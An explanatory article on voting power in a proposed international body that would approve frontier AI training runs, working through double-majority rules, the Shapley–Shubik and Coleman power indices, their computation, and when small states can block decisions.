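# Voting power in an international body for frontier AI: do double majorities give small states a veto?

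## What body would vote on AI training, and what is a double majority?

An international body for frontier AI would be an organisation of states with authority over the most powerful AI systems. In the more detailed designs researchers have drafted, a company could not begin training a very large new system until the body had approved it. Such a body needs a voting rule, which is hard to choose because its members might include states with more than a billion people and states with fewer than a million, and only a handful would be home to companies that train such systems.

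One possible voting rule is the double majority, under which a decision needs support from a minimum number of member states that together hold a minimum share of the members' combined population. The European Union has voted this way since 2014. Another weight, such as money paid in or computing power owned, can replace population. Small states, meaning those with little weight under the rule in use, tend to like the requirement for a minimum number of members because each state counts equally toward it. Others worry that this requirement gives small states a veto.

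### Training runs and the thresholds that define them

A current AI model is a very large collection of numbers, and training is the automated process that sets them. Computers work through enormous amounts of data and adjust the numbers a little at a time to improve the model's performance. A frontier training run trains a model at or near the largest scale of its time and takes thousands of specialised chips.

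The size of a training run is usually measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations, such as multiplications, that the computers perform. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, put the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a four followed by twenty-four zeros.

Regulators care about what a model can do rather than how much computation went into training it, but nobody can test a model before it exists. Anyone who knows the number of chips, their speed and the planned running time can calculate the FLOP in advance. Computing power is also practical to monitor, because AI chips are expensive and come from a concentrated supply chain, which gives inspectors some hope of finding and watching them. Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone to gather more computing power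 than sixteen Nvidia H100 chips provide (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored facility.

Computation is still a crude measure. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows at what scale the danger begins, and better algorithms get more capability from the same computation. A threshold that looks strict when negotiators write it will let through stronger models a few years later. Their plan therefore allows later changes to the threshold, which members can also fight over.

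The designs set very different compute thresholds. Scher and colleagues, who want to halt progress toward superintelligence until it is safe, would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes a joint project modelled on Intelsat, the satellite consortium. Members would need the project's approval for any run of their own above 10²⁷ FLOP, and would have to accept oversight to check that the new model could not meaningfully automate AI research. Scher and colleagues' plan would ban a run the size of DeepSeek-R1's, which Forethought's would allow without approval.

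Prior approval would work roughly like a building permit. A developer would declare the training run it planned and the chips it meant to use. The member states, or officials acting under rules the members had voted for, would then approve the run, perhaps with conditions, or reject it, and inspectors would check that the chips were being used as declared. If the members could not agree, the run would not start. Deadlock would instead let training continue if the body could only halt runs already under way.

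### International authority in December 2026

No intergovernmental body appears to have the power to approve or refuse a training run. The best evidence is that heads of government were still calling for work on a new institution this autumn. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of Finland published on 21 September, leaders from twenty countries and the President of the European Commission urged UN members to "explore creating an international institution". It would set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. Convening states is much less than refusing a run, and neither the United States nor China signed the call. Two months later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres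 calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

Several existing arrangements come near to such a body without having its powers:

- The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has forty experts, who began a three-year term in February, as Mills (2026) reports in *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*. It advises. A November brief, for example, told countries that they could adapt openly available models instead of building at the frontier, as Xinhua reported in *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026).
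- The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a UN forum for building agreement among states. The General Assembly created it together with the panel in August 2025, as Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*
- The UN Security Council, which can bind every UN member, held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI on 23 September. There the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).
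- The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science helps make tests of AI models comparable across countries.
- Nine governments and nine companies signed the declaration that appears in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The developers among them promised mechanisms for shutting down their models, even during training, but the signatories left oversight to national authorities.
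- The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents, as Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* channel. In November their presidents agreed to establish "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).
- China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July, and Mills counts 29 signatory countries.

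So any account of voting power in an AI licensing body has to be about designs, not a record of votes. States already vote on AI in the United Nations, though, and one recent result shows why the voting rule matters. On 25 November a General Assembly committee, in which every state has one vote, approved a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 to 57 with 47 abstentions. The United States and the European Union objected, as EconoTimes reported in *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The stakes were low, since the draft dealt with the UN's role in discussions. If the same states had split the same way over whether an American company could start a training run, a simple count of states would have decided the matter against the United States, whose companies train the strongest models. It is hard to imagine the United States accepting that result, or joining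 the body in the first place.

### Votes held and power held

An alternative to one state, one vote is weighted voting, in which each member's yes counts for a certain number of votes and a proposal passes when the yes votes reach a threshold. A winning coalition is a set of members whose yes votes are enough to pass a proposal, and a blocking coalition is a set that can stop one by refusing to vote yes.

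A member that can block a decision alone is a veto player. For example, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council can defeat a substantive resolution by voting against it. A group has a joint veto when its members can block a decision together but none can block it alone.

A member's number of votes does not by itself determine its power. Petróczy and Csató (2026) illustrate this in *Voting power in the Council of the European Union* with a committee of three. Member A has 4 votes, B has 2 and C has 1, for a total of 7. The table lists what each member can do at each threshold from 4 to 7.

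| Votes needed | Winning coalitions | Who can block |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | A; A and B; A and C; all three | A alone |
| 5 | A and B; A and C; all three | A alone; B and C jointly |
| 6 | A and B; all three | A alone; B alone |
| 7 | all three | each member alone |

A has four votes, B has two and C has one in every row, but their power changes with the threshold. At a threshold of 4, A decides every question alone, and B and C have no influence. At 5, A needs the support of either B or C, so B's extra vote gives it no advantage over C. At 6, A and B must both agree, and C's vote makes no difference. At 7, all three must agree, so C can block any proposal that A can.

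If the threshold is again 4 votes, but at least two of the three members must also vote yes, the rule becomes a simple double majority, with a weight threshold (q = 4) and a member-count threshold (k = 2, with n = 3). A has enough votes but is only one member, while B and C together meet the member count but have only 3 votes. The winning coalitions are A with B, A with C, and all three together. A keeps its veto but can no longer pass a decision alone, and B and C, who had no influence under the weighted vote, now hold a joint veto.

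Those are the same winning coalitions as in the row for 5 votes, so in a committee this small a higher weight threshold could do everything the second condition does. In larger bodies the two thresholds have different effects. Petróczy and Csató find that in the EU, raising one tends to help the largest states, while raising the other helps the smallest.

### The rule in the EU Council

The Council of the European Union brings together one minister from each of the 27 national governments and passes EU law jointly with the European Parliament. It decides some matters unanimously. For many others it uses a qualified majority, which Article 16 of the Treaty on European Union defines by these conditions:

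- at least 55% of the member states vote yes, which at present means 15 of 27 (55% of 27 is 14.85, and states do not come in fractions);
- the states voting yes represent at least 65% of the EU's population;
- any blocking minority contains at least four states.

Under the last condition, a proposal passes if only three states refuse, even if the states in favour have less than 65% of the population. For example, Germany, France and Italy have about 47% of the EU's people in the 2022 figures that Petróczy and Csató use, so the other 24 states fall well short of 65% but can still pass a proposal without them. The exception affects only 21 groups of three states, against some 134 million possible coalitions, so it seldom matters to the arithmetic, and researchers who calculate voting power usually leave it out.

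The Council's double majority is the natural model for a body of very unequal states because it protects the many small states from the few large ones, and most of the people from a majority of small governments. If the Council kept only the population condition, Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Poland, which together have 66% of the population, could pass any law they agreed on against the wishes of the other 22 governments. If it kept only the count of states, the fifteen smallest members could legislate for the whole Union with less than 14% of its people. With both conditions in force, neither group can pass anything without outside support.

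The problem is older than the EU. Petróczy and Csató open their paper with a passage from Lionel Penrose, who was considering a world assembly in 1946 and objected that votes in proportion to population would give the spokesmen of large nations too much power. The Council is also useful to anyone designing an AI body because researchers have measured voting power in it under many thresholds.

The EU Council is only a model. EU governments already share a parliament, a court and a large body of law, but the members of an AI body might share little beyond a fear of the same technology. The AI proposals also do not copy the Council's weights. Scher and colleagues begin with an executive council of the United States and China, while Forethought would weight votes by each member's financial stake and add a count of founding states for major decisions.

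### Power and blocking

People who ask whether a double majority gives small states a veto may want to know either of two things. The first is how much power a single small state has, measured by how often its vote would decide the result across all the ways a vote could go. This is a matter of degree. The second is whether a group of small states can block a decision. For any given group the answer is yes or no, and finding it takes only the two thresholds and some addition.

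Small states can hold a veto as a group even when each has very little power of its own. Malta has 0.12% of the EU's population and cannot block a proposal by itself. But a proposal needs fifteen states in favour, and if any thirteen refuse, only fourteen remain. All thirteen can be small, and Malta can be one of them. A joint veto does not let its holders pass proposals, however. In the three-member committee with a threshold of 5, B and C can stop A whenever they both refuse, but they cannot pass anything without A's votes.

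## How does the Shapley–Shubik index measure a member's power?

The Shapley–Shubik index measures how often a member casts the deciding vote when support for a proposal builds up one member at a time. In *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*, Shapley and Shubik (1954) applied this idea from game theory to legislatures. They had in mind a system similar to a double majority, the US Congress, which represents Americans by state in the Senate and by population in the House. They thought it hard even to describe the net effect of that arrangement without a calculation.

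### Support in random order

Shapley and Shubik imagine the members of a committee declaring their support for a proposal one after another, in random order. The proposal passes as soon as it has enough yes votes, and "the member who voted last is given credit for having passed it" (quoted in Straffin, 1988, *The Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf power indices as probabilities*). That member is pivotal because its vote turns a losing coalition into a winning one. A member's index is the share of all possible orderings in which it is pivotal.

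In the committee of three from the previous section, A has 4 votes, B has 2 and C has 1, and a proposal needs 5 votes to pass.

| Order of support | Running total of votes | Pivotal member |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4, 6, 7 | B |
| A, C, B | 4, 5, 7 | C |
| B, A, C | 2, 6, 7 | A |
| B, C, A | 2, 3, 7 | A |
| C, A, B | 1, 5, 7 | A |
| C, B, A | 1, 3, 7 | A |

A is pivotal in four of the six orderings, so its index is 2/3. B and C have 1/6 each.

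Shapley and Shubik meant the order to stand for enthusiasm, with the keenest members first, not for how real committees vote. Napel explains in *Voting Power* (2017) that the pivotal member should get the credit because it is the least enthusiastic of the members whose support the proposal needs, so the others have to win it over, usually with concessions on details that are still open. In an AI body, a pivotal government might demand stricter inspections before it agreed to a training run. All orderings count equally because the index describes the voting rule before anyone knows which issues will come up or who will side with whom.

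### The formula

Nobody can list the orderings for a body the size of the EU Council, since 27 states can line up in about 10²⁸ ways. Whether a member is pivotal depends only on which members came before it, however, and not on the order in which they came. The formula therefore groups the orderings by the coalition S that precedes member i:

**φᵢ = sum, over every coalition S without i, of [s!(n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]**

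Here φᵢ is the index of member i, n is the number of members in the body and s is the number of members in S. The exclamation mark means a factorial, so 4! is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. By definition, 0! is 1.

The function v equals 1 for a winning coalition and 0 for a losing one, so the second bracket equals 1 if S loses without i but wins with i, and 0 otherwise.

The first bracket is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i. They can arrive in s! orders, and the members who come after i can arrive in (n − s − 1)! orders. The product is the number of orderings in which exactly S comes before i, and dividing it by n!, the total number of orderings, gives the probability. In the committee of three, the coalitions that A turns from losing to winning are B alone (1/6), C alone (1/6) and B with C (1/3), and their probabilities again add up to 2/3.

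This first bracket is larger for very small and very large coalitions than for mid-sized ones because fewer coalitions have those sizes, and member i must be equally likely to arrive in any position. In a body of seven, the bracket is 1/7 when nobody precedes i and 1/140 when three particular members do. There are 20 ways to pick three members from the other six, so the total probability that i arrives fourth is also 1/7. The Banzhaf index, the best-known alternative, gives every coalition the same weight.

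Every ordering has exactly one pivotal member, so the indices of all members add up to 1. This is one of four properties that Napel lists, and the Shapley–Shubik index is the only formula for yes-or-no votes that has all four. Two others, both easy to accept, are that a member's power depends on its role and not its name, and that a member whose vote never matters has an index of zero. The fourth, the transfer property, concerns what happens when two voting rules are combined, and the double majority illustrates it later.

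### A body of seven members

Suppose seven states set up a body to license frontier training runs. Two large states each have 36% of the members' total population, two medium-sized states each have 11%, and three small states each have 2%. A run may go ahead if at least four members vote yes and those members have at least 65% of the population, so k = 4 and q = 65%.

If one large state refuses, the other six members have 64% of the weight, one point short of the threshold, so each large state is a veto player. If both agree, their combined 72% meets the weight threshold, and any two other members bring the count to the required four. The winning coalitions are those that contain both large states and at least two of the other five.

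A small state is pivotal when both large states and exactly one of the other four members come before it. This gives four coalitions, each with s = 3. Each contributes 3! × 3! / 7! = 36/5040 = 1/140 to the small state's index, which is therefore 4 × 1/140 = 1/35.

This calculation doesn't use the small state's population, so it also applies to a medium state. The five states outside the top two together have 5/35, or 1/7, of the power. The two large states are interchangeable, so they split the remaining 6/7 equally.

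| Member | Share of population | Shapley–Shubik index |
|---|---|---|
| Each large state | 36% | 3/7 (42.9%) |
| Each medium state | 11% | 1/35 (2.9%) |
| Each small state | 2% | 1/35 (2.9%) |

A medium state has more than five times the population of a small one but no more power. Its extra people would matter only if a coalition with enough members could fall short of the weight threshold by more than 2 points but no more than 11. That cannot happen here, because the weight threshold is met whenever both large states are in favour and never otherwise. An ordinary weighted vote that gave the large states 4 votes each and everyone else 1, with a threshold of 10, would have the same winning coalitions.

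Such oddities have occurred in practice. Felsenthal and Machover point out in *Enlargement of the EU and Weighted Voting in its Council of Ministers* that Luxembourg had no power in weighted votes between 1958 and 1972. Luxembourg had 1 vote, while every other member had an even number, such as Belgium's 2 and France's 4. A proposal needed 12 votes, so Luxembourg's vote could matter only if the others' votes in favour totalled 11, which was impossible. By 1981, Luxembourg had 2 votes and Denmark and Ireland had 3 each, but all three had equal influence.

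### Pivotal on the count or on the weight

As members join in random order under a double majority, the one in place k completes the count, and some member, perhaps the same one, brings the weight up to q. The proposal passes at whichever moment comes later. A member can therefore be pivotal in either of these ways:

- **On the count:** exactly k − 1 others precede it, and the weight threshold is met once it has joined.
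- **On the weight:** at least k others precede it, and they are short of the weight threshold without it but not with it.

A member is equally likely to arrive in any of the n places, so its index can be written as

**φᵢ = (1/n) × [P + R(k) + R(k + 1) + … + R(n − 1)]**

where P is the chance that k − 1 randomly chosen other members, together with i, reach the weight threshold, and R(s) is the chance that s randomly chosen others miss it without i and reach it with i.

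For a small or medium state in the seven-member body, three of the other six members arrive first. Those three include both large states in 4 of the 20 possible selections, so P is 1/5. A small or medium state can never supply missing weight, so every R is zero and the index is 1/7 × 1/5 = 1/35, as before.

For a large state to be pivotal when it arrives fourth, the first three members must include the other large state. This happens in 10 of 20 selections, so P is 1/2. A large state that arrives later is pivotal if the other large state is already in, because it then supplies the missing weight. The probability of this is 2/3 if four members precede it, 5/6 if five do, and 1 if all six do. The four probabilities add up to 3, and dividing by the seven possible positions gives an index of 3/7. Of this, 1/14 comes from the count and 5/14 from the weight.

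The five lighter states get all of their power from the member-count threshold. Without it, the two large states would decide every vote. Each large state gets five-sixths of its power from the weight threshold.

The split also helps predict what happens when negotiators change the thresholds. A state with very few people can rarely supply missing weight, so its index is close to P divided by n. Raising k increases P, because a larger group is more likely to have enough of the population, while raising q reduces P. The smallest states should therefore want a high member requirement and a low population requirement, which fits the pattern Petróczy and Csató found in the EU.

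Petróczy and Csató calculate an index of 0.83% for Malta and 17.87% for Germany under the Council's present thresholds. The indices they give for the smallest EU members rise almost linearly with population. Extending that trend to a population of zero gives about 0.74%, so a member state with no inhabitants would have roughly nine-tenths of Malta's power, simply by counting as a state.

The smallest member's index can never be more than 1/n. The proof uses a swap from *Monte Carlo Methods for Calculating Shapley-Shubik Power Index in Weighted Majority Games* (Ushioda, Tanaka and Matsui, 2021), which applies it to ordinary weighted votes. In any ordering where a lighter member is pivotal, that member changes places with a heavier one.

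- If the heavier member originally came later, it now joins the same coalition at the same point, bringing at least as much weight, so the coalition wins.
- If the heavier member originally came earlier, the coalition in front of the deciding place has swapped a heavier member for a lighter one. It was losing before and still is, and when the heavier member joins, the result is the same winning coalition as before.

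If a lighter member is pivotal in an ordering, swapping it with a heavier member makes the heavier one pivotal, whichever of the two came first. The swap doesn't change the number of members at any point in the ordering, so the argument also holds for a double majority. Each ordering in which the lighter member is pivotal therefore has its own counterpart in which the heavier one is, so a heavier member never has less power. The smallest member ranks last, so its index cannot exceed the average, which is 1/n because the indices of the n members add up to 1.

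In the EU, the smallest state's index can be at most 1/27, or 3.7%, and Malta's is less than a quarter of that. In a body of a hundred states, the maximum would be 1%. The smallest state reaches the maximum only if all members have equal power, as they do when every decision must be unanimous.

The transfer property follows from comparing the double majority with a looser rule under which meeting either threshold is enough. In each ordering, a proposal passes under the looser rule as soon as one threshold is met, and under the double majority once both are met. Together, these two rules credit the same two members in each ordering as a vote by count alone and a vote by weight alone. A member's index under the double majority therefore equals its index by count alone, plus its index by weight alone, minus its index under the looser rule. For a large state in the seven-member body, that is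 1/7 + 1/2 − 3/14, which is again 3/7.

### Calculating the index for a large body

The formula adds up coalitions instead of orderings, which greatly reduces the computation, but not always enough to make it feasible. According to *Voting power in the European Union enlargement* (2002), checking the coalitions one by one takes on the order of n × 2ⁿ steps for n members. That is about 3.6 billion steps for the EU's 27 members, which a computer can manage. A body with all 193 UN members would have about 10⁵⁸ coalitions, too many for any computer to check.

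The way round this is to count coalitions without listing them. The index depends only on how many coalitions there are of each size and total weight, and a table can hold those numbers. Staudacher, Kóczy and colleagues (2021), in *Computing Power Indices for Weighted Voting Games via Dynamic Programming*, set out how to fill it in, one member at a time:

**C(i, x, c) = C(i − 1, x, c) + C(i − 1, x − wᵢ, c − 1)**

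C(i, x, c) is the number of coalitions of c members with total weight x that can be formed from the first i members on the list, and wᵢ is the weight of member i. Each such coalition either leaves out member i, and so is already counted in the table under the first i − 1 members, or consists of member i and c − 1 earlier members whose weights total x − wᵢ.

For the committee of three, the table starts with the empty coalition. Adding A puts a 1 in the cell for one member and weight 4. Adding B puts a 1 in the cell for one member and weight 2, and another in the cell for two members and weight 6. Adding C to each of these four coalitions, including the empty one, gives four more.

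Here every coalition has its own cell, so the table saves nothing. It helps when many coalitions share a cell, as in the seven-member body, which has 128 coalitions but only 36 combinations of size and weight. For the EU, Petróczy and Csató measure population in units of 10,000 people, which makes about 45,000 units. A coalition can have any of 28 sizes, from 0 to 27 members, so the table has about 1.25 million cells for 134 million coalitions.

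To find the index of a particular member, the computer removes that member from the table by running the same rule backwards. It then adds up the coalitions that the member would turn from losing to winning, multiplying the number at each size by s!(n − s − 1)!/n!. Under a double majority, the relevant cells are:

- at size k − 1, every weight of at least q − wᵢ;
- at size k or more, weights from q − wᵢ up to just below q;
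- at smaller sizes, none.

The member-count threshold adds almost no work, because the table must record coalition sizes anyway. Bhattacherjee, Chakravarty and Sarkar (2022) note that computing the Shapley–Shubik index requires counting the deciding coalitions by size even in an ordinary weighted vote. Their paper, *A General Model for Multi-Parameter Weighted Voting Games*, gives a method for rules with any number of weights. A second weight adds far more work. If a body required a share of population and a share of the world's computing power as well as a number of states, the table would need another dimension, and recording computing power in thousandths would make it about a thousand times larger.

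Multiplying together a factor (1 + yx^w) for each member, where w is the member's weight, gives the same numbers as the table. In each term, the exponent of x is a coalition's weight and the exponent of y is its size. Mann and Shapley (1962), in *Values of Large Games, VI*, used a technique of this kind to calculate exact indices for the US Electoral College, which they treated as a game with 51 players. They found a systematic bias in favour of the larger states.

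Software for a single weighted vote is not enough for the EU, because no set of weights with one threshold can reproduce the Council's rule. Napel mentions this without working through the EU case, but an exchange between two winning coalitions proves it. The first has Germany, France, Italy, Spain, Romania, the Netherlands and nine small states, including Malta and Luxembourg. The second has Germany, France, Italy, Poland, Romania, the Netherlands, Belgium and eight smaller states, with about 71.5% of the population but without Malta and Luxembourg. Both have fifteen members and enough people to win. If Poland changes places with Malta and Luxembourg, the first coalition falls to fourteen states and the second to about 63.4% of the population, so both lose. Under a single weighted vote, at least one would still win, because the exchange leaves their combined weight unchanged, at no less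 than twice the threshold.

Petróczy and Csató calculated exact values for the double majority with powerindices, a Python package by Frank Huettner. The C++ programs from Staudacher and colleagues are for single weighted votes. Both need whole-number weights, and rounding can hide differences between small states. Sozański (2014), in *The Conception of Blocking Power as a Key to the Understanding*, models the Council with population weights that add up to 1,000 and a threshold of 650. On that scale, Malta and Luxembourg would both have a weight of 1 today, and so identical power. A state whose weight rounds to zero would still keep the power it gets from the count of members.

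### Hard cases and sampling

The index is hard to compute in general. Kakimura and Terai (2025), in *Computing Power Indices in Weighted Majority Games with Formal Power Series*, recall a proof that the problem is #P-complete, which means it is among the hardest in a broad class of counting problems. No known method for computing the index keeps the running time manageable as both the number of members and the number of digits in their weights grow.

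The table does not contradict this, because its size depends on how large the weights are. Adding three digits of precision to the weights makes the table a thousand times larger. Kakimura and Terai's algorithm, the fastest they know of, takes about n × q × log q steps for an ordinary weighted vote, while earlier methods took n² × q. The difference is small with 27 members but matters more in a body with hundreds.

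For an AI body, the difficulty is mostly theoretical. Populations can be counted in units of 100,000 people, which makes the world total about 82,000 units. A table for 193 states would then have about 16 million cells, though some of the numbers in them would have more than fifty digits and need special handling.

Sampling is useful when the table becomes too big, for instance because a rule combines several finely measured weights. The computer draws orderings at random and estimates each member's index as the share of orderings in which that member is pivotal. According to Ushioda and colleagues, ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) orderings guarantee an error below ε for any one member with probability 1 − δ. This number does not depend on the size of the body, so estimating an index to within 0.1 percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 1.8 million orderings whether there are 27 members or 193.

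An error of 0.1 points is trivial for Germany but is about an eighth of Malta's index. Reducing it to 0.01 points takes a hundred times as many orderings, about 184 million. Kakimura and Terai also cite a proof that no fast method can approximate every index to within a constant factor, assuming the computer science conjecture that P and NP differ. Sampling is consistent with this proof because it limits the absolute error, and when an index is tiny, a small absolute error can be several times the true value.

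Ushioda and colleagues found a method that needs fewer orderings, especially for light members. The swap that moves the deciding vote from a lighter member to the next heavier one links the orderings into chains. For each ordering drawn, their method divides the credit equally among all the members who are pivotal somewhere along its chain, instead of giving it all to one. This makes the estimates fluctuate less, so the number of orderings needed for the member in place i by weight falls by a factor of i². For the lightest of 27 members that is a factor of 729, which reduces the 184 million orderings to about 253,000. They prove this for ordinary weighted votes, and it also holds under a double majority because the swap works there too.

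## When can small states block a decision?

A small state can block a decision on its own only if the rule requires unanimity or something very close to it. A group of small states can block one much more easily. Each state counts equally in the member count, whatever its population, so the group only has to be large enough to leave fewer than k members outside it, where k is the number of members that must vote in favor.

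### A veto for one member

Under a double majority, an extra yes vote never hurts a proposal. We can therefore test whether a member has a veto by supposing that every other member votes yes. The member has a veto if the proposal still fails, since it would also fail with fewer yes votes, and has no veto if the proposal passes.

When only member i refuses, the others number n − 1 and hold a share 1 − wᵢ of the total weight, where wᵢ is i's own share. They lose if they miss either threshold. With n − 1 votes they miss the member count only if k = n, and they miss the weight threshold if 1 − wᵢ is below q. Member i is therefore a veto player exactly when

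**k = n, or wᵢ > 1 − q**

Unanimity gives every member a veto, whatever its size. Under any lower member-count threshold, a state has a veto only if its share of the population is large enough. In the seven-member body with a population threshold of q = 65%, a veto requires more than 35% of the population, and each large state has 36%. A medium state would have a veto only if q were above 89%, and a small state only if q were above 98%. In the EU Council, Malta would need a population threshold above 99.88%, which amounts to unanimity.

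Since the large states' vetoes rest on one percentage point, lowering q from 65% to 64% removes them. A large state then needs a partner to block, but any other state is enough. Even with a small state it has 38% of the population, which leaves the others two points short. With k still at 4, a small state is now also pivotal when it completes a coalition of one large state and all five lighter ones. There are two such coalitions, and each adds 1/42 to the small state's index, which rises from 2.9% to 7.6%. A large state's index falls from 42.9% to 31.0%.

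The International Bank for Reconstruction and Development (IBRD), the World Bank's original lending arm, amends its charter by double majority. The World Bank's *IBRD Articles of Agreement* require the consent of three-fifths of the members, with 85% of the total voting power. According to the World Bank's *United States* page, the US held 16.05% of IBRD votes in April 2026, just over the 15% that a veto requires. The IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendments of the Articles of Agreement* gives the same two thresholds for amendments to the charter of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Under these thresholds, a member with 0.1% of the votes cannot block an amendment alone, but more than two-fifths of the members can block one together, however few votes they hold. Under both charters, a few amendments, such as changes to the right to withdraw, need every member's consent, so even the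 smallest member can veto them.

### A veto for a group

The test for a group is the same: everyone outside it votes yes, and the group blocks if the proposal still fails. If a group T has t members and a share w(T) of the weight, the outsiders number n − t and hold 1 − w(T). They lose if n − t is less than k or if 1 − w(T) is less than q, so T can block exactly when

**t ≥ n − k + 1, or w(T) > 1 − q**

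A proposal has to meet both thresholds, so a group of states can block it by keeping it below either one. Abe (2026) proves in *Self-Duality and Transfer in Voting Games* that the same holds for any two voting rules that a decision must satisfy together.

The condition on t does not depend on weight, so any n − k + 1 members can block a decision, even if they are the smallest in the body. The table applies this to the seven-member body.

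| Members that must vote yes (k) | Refusals that block by count | Smallest share of population in such a group |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 17% (three small, one medium) |
| 5 | 3 | 6% (three small) |
| 6 | 2 | 4% (two small) |
| 7 | 1 | 2% (one small) |

The three small states cannot block a decision at k = 4. They have only 6% of the population and would need more than 35% to block on that basis, and the other four members are enough to meet the member count. At k = 5, the small states can block together because the other four are one vote short. Negotiators can quickly check any draft by counting the larger members. If there are fewer than k, the small states have a joint veto. The rule works for any dividing line between small and large members, but the result depends on which one they choose.

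The UN Security Council has a joint veto of this kind as well as the permanent members' individual vetoes. A resolution needs nine of fifteen votes, so any seven members can block it, even if all seven are among the ten elected members.

A joint veto is fragile when it needs every member of the group. At k = 5, if the three small states in the seven-member body oppose a training run, its supporters have to win over only one of them. A small concession can be enough, because each small state knows that either of the others might accept first. At k = 6, the supporters would have to win over two.

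A state can help block a decision without voting against it. Felsenthal and Machover note that in the EU Council an abstention or an absence counts as a no under qualified majority voting. Where the Council needs unanimity, an absence still counts as a no, but an abstention counts as a yes. An AI body would also have to decide how to count abstentions and absences, and the choice matters most to small states with few diplomats. If the thresholds apply to the whole membership, a government that never sends a delegate adds to every blocking coalition, but if they apply only to the members present, staying away doesn't block by itself.

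### Power to prevent and power to initiate

We can know which groups can block a decision without knowing how often a single member's choice changes the outcome. In *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, Coleman (1968) distinguished a member's power to stop decisions from its power to bring them about. He counted every possible coalition once, regardless of the order in which members join.

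Suppose a body of n members has W winning coalitions among its 2ⁿ possible ones, and member i turns hᵢ losing coalitions into winning ones by joining them. The same number of winning coalitions would lose if i left. Leech (2002), in *The Use of Coleman's Power Indices to Inform the Choice of Voting*, rules, sets out the measures as follows:

- **Power to prevent** is hᵢ / W, the share of winning coalitions that member i can defeat by leaving.
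- **Power to initiate** is hᵢ / (2ⁿ − W), the share of losing coalitions that member i can rescue by joining.
- **Decisiveness** is W / 2ⁿ, the share of all coalitions that win. Coleman called it the power of a collectivity to act.

In the seven-member body with k = 5 and q = 65% as before, a winning coalition must contain both large states and at least three of the other five. There are 10 ways to choose three, 5 to choose four and 1 to choose all five, so 16 of the 128 coalitions win, and decisiveness is 12.5%.

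A small state's vote changes the outcome when both large states and exactly two of the other four lighter states are in favour, which can happen in 6 ways. Its power to prevent is 6/16, or 37.5%, and its power to initiate is 6/112, or 5.4%. Each of those six coalitions has four members without the small state, so its weight in the Shapley–Shubik index is 4! × 2! / 7! = 1/105, and the small state's index is 6/105, or 5.7%. The other rows are calculated the same way.

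| k | Shapley–Shubik index of a small state | Power to prevent | Power to initiate | Decisiveness of the body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.9% | 15% | 3.9% | 20.3% |
| 5 | 5.7% | 38% | 5.4% | 12.5% |
| 6 | 9.5% | 67% | 3.3% | 4.7% |
| 7 | 14.3% | 100% | 0.8% | 0.8% |

A small state's index rises with each increase in k and is five times as high at k = 7 as at k = 4. Its power to initiate decisions peaks at k = 5 and then falls sharply. A government that considered only the index would ask for unanimity, which would let it block any decision but leave it almost no power to initiate one. A government that wanted the body to act on some matters, such as common inspection standards, would do better with k = 5.

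The large states have a veto in every row, so their power to prevent is always 100%. But as k rises from 4 to 7, their index falls from 42.9% to 14.3%, and their power to initiate falls from 25.5% to 0.8%. Raising the member count makes it harder for them to get a decision passed and gives other members more power to block one.

John Maynard Keynes saw this drawback of high thresholds during the negotiations that created the IMF. Leech recounts that the United States expected to hold 33% of the votes and wanted major decisions to need four-fifths, which would give it a veto. Keynes objected in 1943 that the rule would limit American power to obtain changes as much as it increased American power to stop them. The Americans distrusted the new institutions and insisted on the rule. Leech measured the top five members' power at the IMF's present 85% threshold and found that the United States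 had total power to prevent decisions, while every other measure of the five members' power was close to zero.

The ratio of a member's power to prevent to its power to initiate is (2ⁿ − W) / W, which is the same for every member because both powers have hᵢ as their numerator. In the seven-member body, each state's power to prevent is about 4 times its power to initiate at k = 4, 7 times at k = 5, 20 times at k = 6 and 127 times at k = 7. Whenever fewer than half of all coalitions win, every member, large or small, has more power to prevent decisions than to initiate them.

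Coleman judged that the Security Council's structure had left it almost unable to act from the start, and that enlargement made it even less able to act. The original Council had eleven members and needed seven votes, including those of all five permanent members, so 57 of the 2,048 possible coalitions could pass a decision, or 2.8%. With fifteen members and nine votes required, 848 of 32,768 can, or 2.6%. Both figures count a permanent member's abstention as a refusal, which in practice it is not.

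Petróczy and Csató do not treat higher decisiveness as better, since decisions may be less stable when many different combinations of states can win. But protecting small states through the member count can make proposals much less likely to pass. Baldwin and Widgren (2003), in *The Draft Constitutional Treaty's Voting Reform Dilemma*, calculated that an EU of 27 members would pass 21.9% of random proposals if it required 60% of the population and 50% of the states. Requiring 50% of the population and 60% of the states instead would shift power from large states to small ones and halve the figure to 11.1%. The population requirement blocks fewer proposals because a few big countries can meet most of it between them, while each country adds only one vote to the member count.

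### One index for stopping and acting

The Shapley–Shubik index cannot distinguish a member's power to block decisions from its power to pass them. Every voting rule has a dual, a rule under which a coalition wins if it could block under the original. The Shapley–Shubik index gives each member the same value under both rules, and Abe calls such an index self-dual.

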